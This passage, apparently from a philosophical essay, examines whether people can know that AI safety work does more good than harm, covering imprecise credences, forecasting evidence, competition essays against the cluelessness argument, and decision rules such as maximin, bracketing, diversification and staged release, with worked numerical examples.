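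But rounding throws away information that a forecaster has, whereas an imprecise credence is supposed to record that she lacks it. DiGiovanni also objects that "better decisions" here means better on average over some collection of past decisions. Using that average assumes that the present decision resembles those past ones, in known proportions. That assumption is reasonable for next year's elections, and Shulman's point holds there. The dispute is over whether it is reasonable for the effects of an alignment paper over a million years.

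*The learning trap*, another competition entry, tries to get past this by simulation. It compares an agent with precise beliefs to agents with imprecise ones, including one that keeps to the status quo whenever its options are incomparable. As DiGiovanni understands one of its models, an agent that spends time exploring unfamiliar options and then exploits the best of them does better than an agent that sticks to what it knows. He accepts this for an agent with enough time, but says nobody knows how much time humanity has or how much harm the exploring would do.

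### A series of choices that ends in a loss

Elga's own objection to imprecise credences uses a second bet, which the onlooker hears about straight after the first. It pays $15 if the next thing is *not* toothpaste and loses $10 if it is, so its expected value is 15 − 25p, which is +$12.50 at 10% and −$5 at 80%. Each bet is incomparable with declining, so she may decline both, even though accepting both is certain to gain her $5. Someone with a single credence would never decline both, because the first bet is favourable above 40% and the second below 60%.

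The onlooker only misses a gain. Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), examines cases in which someone with incomparable options can end up with a loss. Suppose a funder has two probability distributions, and her grants have these expected values:

| Grant | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 10 | 2 |
| Campaign | 4 | 6 |
| Research, after paying a fee of 1 | 9 | 1 |

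She has promised the money to research. Someone offers to switch it to the campaign, and she may agree because neither grant is better under both distributions. He then offers to switch it back for a fee of 1. She may agree again, because neither the campaign nor the research grant minus the fee is better under both distributions. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with the original grant minus the fee, which is worse under both distributions than keeping the original grant.

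Using a single set of numbers would protect her. She could accept both switches only if she valued the campaign at least as highly as the research and also valued the research minus 1 at least as highly as the campaign, and these can't both be true.

She could also protect herself by remembering that she gave up the research grant for nothing and refusing to buy it back. Gustafsson's argument excludes this by assuming decision-tree separability, the principle that what it is rational to do now depends only on the options that remain. DiGiovanni finds that principle much less plausible than his own premises. Rejecting it oddly implies that two funders with the same beliefs and the same offer could rightly act differently because one of them used to hold the research grant. But people do let past commitments guide them, and it often serves them well.

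The bigger weakness is that the funder can avoid the loss without learning which grant is better. If she weights the distributions equally, research is worth 6 and the campaign 5. If she gives the first distribution a weight of 30%, research is worth 4.4 and the campaign 5.4. Either set of weights protects her from the trick, but she would fund research under the first set and the campaign under the second. The argument gives her a reason to keep track of her choices, but it provides no evidence about whether safety research helps.

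### Deferring to a better-informed self

Caspar Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010) raises a harder problem, because there are no past choices to remember. In a version with the same two grants, someone tosses a fair coin to decide which grant goes into the left envelope and which into the right, seals both, and adds a bonus of 1 unit to the left one. The left envelope is worth 8 on average under the first distribution and 5 under the second, while the right is worth 7 and 4, so the funder should plainly take the left.

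Yet if she looked inside and found the research grant in the left envelope, that envelope would be worth 11 or 3, against 4 or 6 for the campaign. If she found the campaign there, it would be worth 5 or 7, against 10 or 2 for the grant. In both cases the envelopes are incomparable. So she prefers the left one now, but knows she would have no preference after looking, whatever she found. This can't happen to someone with a single set of weights, because if the left envelope is worth 1 more on average, it must be worth more in at least one of the two cases.

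Taking the free unit and deferring to one's better-informed self both seem sensible, but incomparability forces people to give up one of them. Christian Tarsney and colleagues (2025) have developed this argument further. DiGiovanni said it was the one published criticism that neither his original series nor his reading list had covered. He now answers that such principles don't show which option has the better expected consequences, so they can't justify preferring either.

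That is true, but the conflict remains. In the discussion of Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026), Jesse Clifton suggested resolving it by adding more probability distributions until the funder's present preferences match the ones she expects to have. Thornley replied that some of the added distributions would have to link the result of a fair coin flip to an unrelated fact about the world, which no reasonable person believes. Incomparability therefore has a real drawback, and whether it is worse than inventing a number depends on how arbitrary the number would be.

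### Whether everyday choices have the same problem

Greaves and MacAskill argued in 2025 that unawareness is no deeper a challenge than ordinary uncertainty, because in both cases people lack information about the consequences of their actions but can still weigh the possibilities against each other. DiGiovanni thinks the two differ, because a gambler can say exactly what she wins or loses, while someone who pictures "a misaligned AI takes over" has no definite outcome to value.

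In practice, hardly anyone weighs fully specified outcomes. A surgeon who warns of "complications" is grouping thousands of different futures together, but can still say how bad they are on average because many earlier patients had them. Coarse categories are harmless when there are records of past cases to average over. There are no such records for AI takeovers, so DiGiovanni is right about that example, but the problem is the lack of records rather than the coarseness of the category.

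West (2026) sides with Greaves and MacAskill in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*. He models unawareness as a shortage of thinking time, where a person knows the relevant facts but hasn't worked out everything that follows from them. In this model, she can estimate how much she is still missing and keep thinking until the risk is low enough. The model suits a team that hasn't yet asked how governments would use its method, but it helps less with facts that nobody has, such as what aliens would do with the space that people never reach.

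Richard Ngo objects that people choosing a flat or a career also overlook possibilities and lack precise models, and presumably they aren't clueless. DiGiovanni accepts this and proposes that two actions become incomparable when the verdict depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Having a smoke alarm is better than not having one, however someone imagines the fires that might break out in her house. But in DiGiovanni's example of AI control research, a different guess about how good a future run by benevolent humans would be was enough to turn the estimated benefit into harm.

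The threshold is sensible, but it isn't obvious which choices fall on which side, which is Jim Buhler's main point in *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026). DiGiovanni recognises some version of the problem and holds that the line must come somewhere before "promoting the impartial good". Buhler answers that in at least some contrived situations, a person could justifiably compare actions even by that standard. The line is blurred, but not every case is doubtful. A claim about the next billion years is probably beyond it. Judging whether a safety test makes an accident less likely over the next ten years is much closer to the judgments people make every day.

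### Whether intuition need only beat chance

Lewis's second argument relies on a weaker assumption, that intuitions about which actions do more good are slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If a person's hunches are right 50.5% of the time and the stakes are the same whether she is right or wrong, following them is better on average than ignoring them. Lewis points out that people beat chance on hard geopolitical questions, and thinks that judging which actions do good is similar enough for them to beat chance there too.

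Research on forecasting supports him on short-range forecasts. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe volunteers who did consistently well in a tournament whose questions mostly had answers within a year. The best of them were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary participants were 100 days ahead. But in Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead.

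Longer forecasts can sometimes show skill. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) checked predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, some of them for 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Forecasting skill evidently fades faster for some subjects than for others.

Good estimates also depend on feedback. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found in the 1970s that American weather forecasters' probabilities of rain were fairly close to how often it rained. Forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, but nobody has ever learned whether an action improved the whole future. Nobody has therefore had the chance to correct a tendency to mistake harmful actions for beneficial ones, or the reverse.

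Both sides can therefore cite the same studies. Michael Dickens, who checked the estimate for Alex Bores's campaign, argued in his shortlisted entry that anyone who trusts good forecasters about next year already accepts evidence from situations that don't quite match. In his view, such evidence gets weaker as the match gets worse, but it still counts. DiGiovanni agrees that near-term success is some evidence, but he finds no principled way to weigh it against the biases in which possibilities people think of and the results of explicit models. If someone claims that her intuition about this weighing is also better than chance, he raises the same problem for that intuition.

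Suppose a forecaster's edge over chance is 20 percentage points and halves every five years. After fifty years it is about 0.02 points. It never reaches zero, and Lewis's argument needs only that it stay positive. But a bias that lowers her accuracy by a tenth of a point and doesn't fade would by then leave her hunches worse than a coin toss. The argument therefore depends on whether skill or bias lasts longer, and no study has measured either over such a period.

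This exchange matters most for safety work, and it is unresolved. The studies make it reasonable to form a best guess about effects over a few years that can later be checked, but they give little support to a best guess about effects over the rest of history.

### The prize-winning essays

The competition's three judges were Andreas Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni. According to Aldred and Tremlett, the entries did not change their minds significantly, and they withheld a prize of up to $50,000 meant for an exceptional essay. Since all three had written in defence of cluelessness, their verdict is weak evidence that the argument survived, and their comments on the winners are more useful.

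Elliott Thornley won first prize with an attack on both the normative premise, that preferring an action requires grounds to expect better total consequences, and the step from the premises to the conclusion. Suppose a person's credence in some claim ranges from below 1% to above 99%. She can save 100 people if the claim is true, save 100 people if it is false, or save one person for certain. Neither of the large options beats the certain one under every probability. But she could toss a fair coin to choose between them, and then

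expected lives saved = ½ × 100p + ½ × 100(1 − p) = 50

whatever p is. The coin toss beats saving one person under every probability in her range, so even by DiGiovanni's standard some actions are better than others. In general, an action that isn't the best under any of her distributions loses to some lottery over the alternatives.

Thornley concludes that clueless people should choose an action that is the single best one under at least one of their distributions, for example the distribution they would name if forced to. He first offered a quick test for bad actions, reasoning that giving $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation must be bad because nobody could think it better than both giving $4.99 and giving $5.01. He conceded that the test doesn't work after a commenter pointed out that failing to be better isn't the same as being worse.

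Clifton called the argument "really neat" but raised two doubts. One is that a preference for the coin toss disappears once the coin lands, much as the funder's preference disappears when she opens the envelopes. The other is that an action can be best under one distribution and terrible under another. In his example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one distribution, and leaving to campaign for a pause might be best under another. Thornley's rule would permit either. Thornley has a good case against the claim that no action is ever better than another, but his rule doesn't establish whether safety work helps.

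In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, argues against the maximality rule, which can make actions with imprecise values incomparable. He imagines an action whose expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing an enormous amount of it. Under the rule, this action is incomparable with doing nothing. He proposes instead that one action can be better than another to a degree. As one illustration, he divides the midpoint of the range by half its width, so a range from −1 to 100 scores 49.5 ÷ 50.5, or 0.98, and a range from −5 to 10 scores 0.33.

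Clifton objected that a rule based on midpoints can reverse its verdict when the same background consequences are added to both options. Vinding himself worked out a case with four distributions:

| Option | Expected values | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −1 |
| A with background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −1 |
| B with background | −1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 |

The background adds −1, −1, 1 and 1 to both options, so the difference between them is the same as before, but B has moved ahead. Vinding thinks this may reflect a real disagreement about what a comparison should depend on, and he isn't committed to midpoints. DiGiovanni had some sympathy for the criticism of maximality, but he worried that for safety work the ends of the range are so vague that nobody can say whether the top is further from zero than the bottom. If so, a score of 0.33 is as arbitrary as the single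 estimate it was meant to replace.

The other second prize went to a writer using the name Impartial Partially, who also rejects the normative premise. On this view, people should ask how an action affects each person separately and set aside the people for whom they can't tell. If the action is better for at least one of the remaining people and worse for none of them, they should do it. DiGiovanni said the essay had moved him towards this version of the idea, but he doubted that it would guide many choices. Giving to a malaria charity seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, so the donor is still unsure whether it does more good than harm.

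Marc Moffett challenges the same premise in his shortlisted entry, which the judges thought particularly well argued but less significant for action. He describes a donor who compares everything she can find out about two charities, finds no difference and tosses a coin. Her choice is arbitrary, but she is still acting for the good of others, and Moffett thinks altruism can't require more of her. That may clear her of blame, but it gives her no reason to think the charity she picked will do more good than the other.

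## How to decide when the sign is in doubt

A team that can't tell whether its work does good on balance still has to decide what to do with it. Suppose it has finished a safety method and can publish it, share it privately with a few companies, or do nothing. Publishing is worth +10 if it barely speeds up AI and −8 if it speeds AI up a lot. Private sharing is worth +4 or −1 in the same two cases, because fewer companies use the method and fewer race ahead with it. Doing nothing is worth 0, because net impact is the difference from what would have happened anyway.

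### One choice under several rules

If the team puts the chance of a large speed-up at 40%, the expected values are

publish: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = +2.8  
share privately: 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = +2.0

A team that maximises expected value will therefore publish. A team that follows maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, will do nothing. A team that follows minimax regret will share privately. This rule chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best one in hindsight. Private sharing falls 6 units short of publishing if the speed-up is small and 1 unit short of doing nothing if it is large, so its maximum regret is 6, the lowest of the three.

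| Option | Small speed-up | Large speed-up | Expected value at 40% | Worst case | Largest regret | Expected value at 20% | Expected value at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | +10 | −8 | **+2.8** | −8 | 8 | +6.4 | −2.6 |
| Share privately | +4 | −1 | +2.0 | −1 | **6** | +3.0 | +0.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns are for a team that can only say the chance is between 20% and 70%. Private sharing is better than doing nothing throughout that range. Publishing is better than private sharing only below 46% and better than doing nothing only below 56%, so it is incomparable with both. The maximality rule therefore permits publishing or private sharing but excludes doing nothing, even though the team hasn't settled on a single number.

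Each rule has a weakness. The expected-value result depends on the 40% figure, and at 47% the rule favours private sharing. Maximin would reject any project with even a one-in-a-million chance of backfiring, since doing nothing always scores 0. It could also lead to the opposite choice if the team scored the state of the world instead of the team's own impact, because the worst case of doing nothing might then be an accident that the method would have prevented.

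Adding an option that nobody would choose can change which option is best under minimax regret. Suppose the team could also campaign against all methods of this kind, at a value of −20 if the speed-up is small and +12 if it is large. The largest regret would then be 13 for private sharing and 12 for doing nothing. Minimising the largest regret would now mean doing nothing, even though the rule would reject the campaign, whose largest regret is 30.

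### Doing well enough across many futures

Analysts who advise on floods or climate policy often recommend choosing an option that works acceptably in almost any scenario. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, call this robust satisficing. The decision-maker first decides what outcome would be good enough, then picks the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances.

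*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines the version that RAND researchers developed. In one study it describes, analysts compared a carbon tax, clean-technology subsidies and a combination of the two across 1,611 simulated futures. The combination outperformed the tax alone when both severe climate damage and certain departures from standard economics were at least moderately likely. A safety team could run a similar exercise, but it would need a model of how companies and governments react to a new method, and the simulated futures would be no more reliable than that model.

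In the publishing example, the rule measures how much of the range from 20% to 70% gives each option a satisfactory expected value.

| Expected value that counts as good enough | Publish | Share privately | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| +1 | 60% | 80% | 0% |
| +2 | 49% | 40% | 0% |

The rule selects private sharing if the team will settle for +1, and publishing if it insists on +2. At a threshold of 0, private sharing and doing nothing tie. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest breaking such ties by excluding any option that another beats in every scenario, which leaves private sharing. They found no guidance in the RAND literature on where to set the threshold. The team therefore doesn't have to estimate how likely a large speed-up is, but it does have to decide how much good is enough, which is also hard.

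One could instead pick the option that is best over the largest part of the range. Publishing would then win by 52% to 48%. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this rule to an election in which each probability votes for its favourite, and similar candidates can split the vote. If the team had two ways to publish, each slightly better than the other over half of that 52%, each would get 26% and private sharing would win. Robust satisficing avoids this because it works like approval voting, in which a voter can support every acceptable candidate.

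Mogensen and Thorstad also raise a more awkward problem. The percentages in the table weight every part of the range equally. That looks very much like assuming that every chance between 20% and 70% is equally likely, which in effect puts the chance at 45%. At 45%, publishing has the higher expected value, at 1.9 against 1.75. A defender can reply that no number in the range is the true one, so the weights aren't probabilities. They aren't sure this will persuade people, partly because the analysts themselves often call the probabilities "unknown", which implies that true ones exist.

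### Simple rules

Nobody can run a large simulation study before every decision. In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) address the worry that cluelessness about the long run would either paralyse people or demand endless deliberation. They respond by distinguishing substantive rationality, which concerns the choice itself, from procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reaches it. A person can decide sensibly by following a simple rule, or heuristic, without knowing whether the result is best for the whole future.

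That is a good defence of the person, but it doesn't show the rule leads to good results. DiGiovanni objects in *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?* that a rule's success in local matters is little reason to expect success over the whole future. In their later paper, Mogensen and Thorstad accept much the same point about robust satisficing. They write that if people had good evidence about which ways of deciding work over centuries, people wouldn't be so uncertain in the first place.

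Heuristics are easier to defend over shorter periods. A funder who prefers projects with few steps between the grant and the benefit can check after three years whether the early steps happened. But she will turn down some valuable projects because they are complicated.

### Spreading the risk

One entry in the 2026 competition for essays against DiGiovanni's argument recommends diversifying across several kinds of project with different time horizons and different accounts of how they help. Its author thinks people can do this without comparing every option's expected value.

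Besides reducing the role of luck, diversification can make a funder's overall impact positive even when each project alone might do harm. Imagine one project that tightens human control over AI and another that stops any one group from gaining too much power over it. The first is worth +6 if the main danger is an AI escaping control and −2 if it is a small group seizing power. The second is worth −2 in the first case and +6 in the second. A funder who gives half her money to each gets +2 in both cases.

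Diversification works only if the projects fail under different assumptions. If the second project were instead worth +5 and −3, the mixture would be worth +5.5 or −2.5, and the same mistake could still make the funding harmful. Diversification can also lower the expected value when the funder has evidence about which danger is greater. If she is 80% sure that the main danger is an escaping AI, the first project alone is worth 4.4 on average, more than twice as much as the mixture. Small grants may also leave every project with too little money to succeed.

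### Finding out more

In the publishing example, a team that knew how much the method would speed up AI could publish in the good case and do nothing in the bad one. At a 40% chance of a large speed-up, that would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 units on average, which is 3.2 more than the team expects from publishing without that knowledge. A test that is right 80% of the time would add about 1.5 units, and one that is right 60% of the time would add only 0.2. A month of interviews with engineers at AI companies might be worth the delay, but asking two friends probably isn't.

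Research of this kind can also do harm. Studying how companies would use the method may show them how to use it, and the accidents the method would have prevented continue during the study. Also, most of the information people can get is about the next few years.

### Whose options stay open

The competition entry also recommends reversible actions. Publishing a method can't be undone, but a team that withholds it now can still publish it next year. In principle, if keeping an option open requires no sacrifice, having it can't hurt a careful decision-maker, because she can always decline to use it.

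Karnofsky thinks this reasoning fails in politics. He told 80,000 Hours that giving a government an option is "not a neutral intervention", because whoever is in power later may not share the goals of the people who campaigned for that option.

A law that lets a government halt AI training, for example, might be worth +10 if the government uses it to prevent a disaster and −15 if it uses it to cripple the companies' political opponents. The law does good on average only if the chance of the good use is more than 60%. Campaigners can limit the damage by pushing for a court approval requirement or a two-year expiry date, but those limits might also stop the government from acting in time.

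The same problem arises on a smaller scale whenever one person creates an option and another decides whether to use it. A company's founders may preserve the ability to slow down, then hand the decision to executives who would never do so. Even a donor who saves her money for later may have different values by the time she spends it, and the best opportunities may be gone.

### Setting aside what one cannot weigh

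Many people react to cluelessness by ignoring the effects they can't judge and acting on the ones they can. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) turn this instinct into a formal rule called bracketing. They present it as an alternative to maximising total expected value, not a shortcut for doing so.

Their main example is Mogensen's comparison of malaria nets with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, simplified to three beneficiaries. The nets are worth 10 units to a child who would have died, and the wish is worth 1 unit to a sick child. Future generations get −100 if the world runs short of resources and +50 if it doesn't. The chance of a shortage is 30% if the donor pays for the wish, but between 30% and 80% if she pays for nets, because saving lives may increase the population.

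wish: 1 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = +6  
nets, at 30%: 10 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = +15  
nets, at 80%: 10 + 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 100 = −60

The donor can't compare the charities when she counts everyone. She knows which is better for the two children together, by 10 to 1, but not which is better for future generations. Under bracketing, she sets future generations aside and buys the nets.

*Impartial Partially* drops each person for whom it is unclear which option is better. This is the obvious method, but it can go badly wrong. Suppose a donor must choose between two options. Option A gives 1 unit to Cal and 10 units to either Ann or Ben. Option B gives 20 units to whichever of Ann and Ben option A leaves out. The donor has no idea which of them that will be, so she can't tell which option is better for Ann or which is better for Ben. If she drops both, only Cal remains, and she picks A, which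 is certain to bring 11 units in total, even though B is certain to bring 20.

Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer to look for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom the donor can compare the options. Here the largest group is all three people, and the donor picks B. If several such groups favour different options, the rule doesn't determine which to choose.

This version has problems too. It can rank three options in a circle, with each better than the next, although its authors show how someone who plans ahead can avoid trading in circles at a loss. They also admit that the rule may not require people to gather information that would let them judge an effect they now set aside, even when doing so seems clearly right, which is a serious gap for anyone working on a new technology.

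People can usually judge near-term effects better than distant ones, so bracketing tends to favour near-term causes, as Kollin and colleagues say. This doesn't exclude all safety work. A method that makes medical software less likely to give patients the wrong dose has identifiable beneficiaries in the next few years. But the work would have to compete with malaria nets and animal welfare on its near-term effects, without counting the benefits to the vast future that usually make it look important.

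DiGiovanni, who also co-wrote the paper, has argued elsewhere that the grouping of effects is arbitrary. A safety team could say it is confident that its method will protect patients and clueless about everything else, which would give it a reason to publish. It could also say it is confident that the method will help some dictator somewhere and clueless about the rest, which would give it a reason not to. Requiring the largest possible groups prevents the team from choosing the grouping it likes, but if the team can't weigh the patients against the dictator's victims, the rule gives no answer.

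It is also unclear what the groups should consist of. Grouping by person seems natural, but many future people would exist under only one of the options. Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions of space and time instead, which makes comparisons easier, but it is hard to see why a cubic kilometre of the year 2300 should matter morally apart from the people in it. Bracketing is still the most careful defence of a widespread habit, though Kollin and colleagues don't claim that it is complete.

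### Which mistake to fear more

Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, recommends that researchers accept more false negatives in order to have fewer false positives. A false positive is a belief that a method for aligning AI will work when it won't, and a false negative is a belief that it won't work when it would. Worley expects advanced AI to turn out either very well or catastrophically, so rejecting a good method would only delay the benefits, whereas trusting a bad one could end in catastrophe.

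Worley applies this to philosophical questions that nobody can settle, such as whether moral facts exist, by asking which assumption would do the least damage if it were wrong. Suppose engineers build an AI that assumes moral facts exist, and it concludes that the Golden Rule is one. Alice wants cake and wants nobody else to have any. The AI may reason that since she doesn't want others to have cake, she shouldn't have any either, and so give her an outcome she hates because of a moral fact that may not exist. Worley would rather build an AI that stays undecided about moral facts, even though it might take longer to learn what people value.

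Rejecting a method when in doubt is sensible for someone deciding whether to trust an untested design with great power. If a false positive is 99 times as bad as a false negative, she should use the design only if she is more than 99% sure that it works. But rejecting a good method can do more harm than a delay if someone else builds a dangerous AI in the meantime. Suppose a rival is about to release a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and would adopt a method that cuts the chance to 10%. Withholding the method because it isn't 99% reliable would leave the risk at 20%.

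There is also less reason to fear false positives in ordinary research. In the publishing example, wrongly publishing loses 8 units and wrongly doing nothing loses 10. If a funder faced a hundred such choices, each with a 40% chance of a large speed-up, she would lose 280 units on average by always doing nothing rather than always publishing, and 80 by always insisting on private sharing.

Caution can also change who has influence. If careful teams hold back their methods and careless ones don't, companies will get more of their ideas from careless teams. Jan's group, which kept several ways of improving language models to itself, later had trouble raising money. A funder who wants people to hold back dangerous work therefore has to be willing to pay for results nobody else will see.

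### Releasing in stages

The BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* describes how planners can test flood walls against many possible futures and use the failures to think of new designs. Similarly, the team may benefit more from finding a better option than from finding a better rule for choosing among its current three.

The team could share its method privately first, watch what the companies do, and publish only if they don't speed up much. Assume that waiting reduces the benefit of publication from 10 to 9, and that the team overlooks a quarter of large speed-ups, in which case it publishes and loses 8. If q is the chance of a large speed-up, then

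expected value = 9(1 − q) − q(0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 1) = 9(1 − q) − 2.75q

| Chance of a large speed-up | Publish at once | Share privately only | Release in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +6.4 | +3.0 | +6.7 |
| 40% | +2.8 | +2.0 | +4.3 |
| 70% | −2.6 | +0.5 | +0.8 |

Staged release beats the other options across the whole range, so the team doesn't need to know where in the range the true chance lies. But its advantage is small at either end. If the team lost 1.5 units to the delay instead of 1, publishing at once would be better at a 20% chance. If the team overlooked more than about 30% of large speed-ups, never publishing would be better at a 70% chance. The companies in the first stage would also get a head start on everyone else, and a few friendly companies may not behave like the rest of the industry.

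### Consulting, predicting and stopping

Asking others before acting alone is the main defence against the unilateralist's curse. The most useful people to ask are those who would notice different harms, such as a product manager who knows how her company would use the method, or a human rights lawyer who knows how a police state would use it. Consultation takes time, and it can spread the information that the team is unsure about releasing. If ten people each have a 3% chance of leaking the method, the chance of at least one leak is 26%. To reduce this risk, a team can often describe the likely effects of a method without explaining how it works.

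Before starting, the team can also write down how its project might do harm, with a probability and a date. "Companies might race" is too vague to check. An outsider could later check "At least two of the five companies that receive the method will bring forward a release within a year and mention the method as a reason," to which the team might give a 10% chance. A funder who collected 20 such predictions, each at 10%, would expect about two of the harms to happen. If six did, she should suspect that her grantees were underestimating the risks, because six or more would happen only about once in 90 tries if the estimates were accurate and the events unrelated. One drawback is that people may start to watch only the harms that are easy to write down. Another is that a published list could give someone ideas for doing harm.

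A stopping condition commits people in advance to acting on such predictions. A rule of this kind might have led OpenAI to act on the signs its staff saw in May 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the rule has to allow for false alarms. Suppose 10 of a funder's 100 projects are harmful, and a warning sign appears in 8 of those 10 and in 18 of the 90 sound ones. If she cancels every project that shows the sign, 18 of the 26 cancellations will be mistakes. She would do better to pause those projects and ask someone independent to review them.

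Funders can build this into a grant by paying in instalments. But a grantee who will lose her salary if she reports a harm has a strong reason not to look for one. Funders could promise six months' pay to anyone who ends her own project for good reason, which would cost little compared with years of funding something harmful.

### Personal fit and honesty

Karnofsky puts less weight on estimates of impact in his career advice. He told 80,000 Hours that if he would be miserable working on AI and happy working on another cause, he should probably give that a lot of weight, partly because it is healthy for a community to spread out a little. He also said he wouldn't give up an incredible opportunity to help farm animals or the global poor for mediocre AI work he disliked.

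Choosing work by personal fit makes sense when estimates of impact are noisy, because people usually know much more about whether they like a job and do it well than about its effect on the future. But fit affects the size of someone's impact, not its sign. A brilliant researcher who loves a harmful project will do more harm than a bored one. Choosing by fit can also crowd people into pleasant jobs and leave dull ones unfilled, such as checking whether a monitoring system is switched on.

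DiGiovanni thinks honesty and promises can still guide people. Neither requires forecasts. For example, a researcher can refuse to deceive a regulator about what a model can do, and tell colleagues about evidence that her method has failed. Karnofsky, as quoted in *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, thinks obeying common-sense morality often has unexpectedly good results. DiGiovanni's doubts about heuristics apply to that claim, but not to honesty for its own sake.

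Such rules also have drawbacks. A promise to publish all results could oblige a laboratory to release something dangerous, so the laboratory should think carefully before making one. Honesty also leaves many decisions unsettled, because a researcher can publish her method, share it privately or abandon it without lying to anyone.
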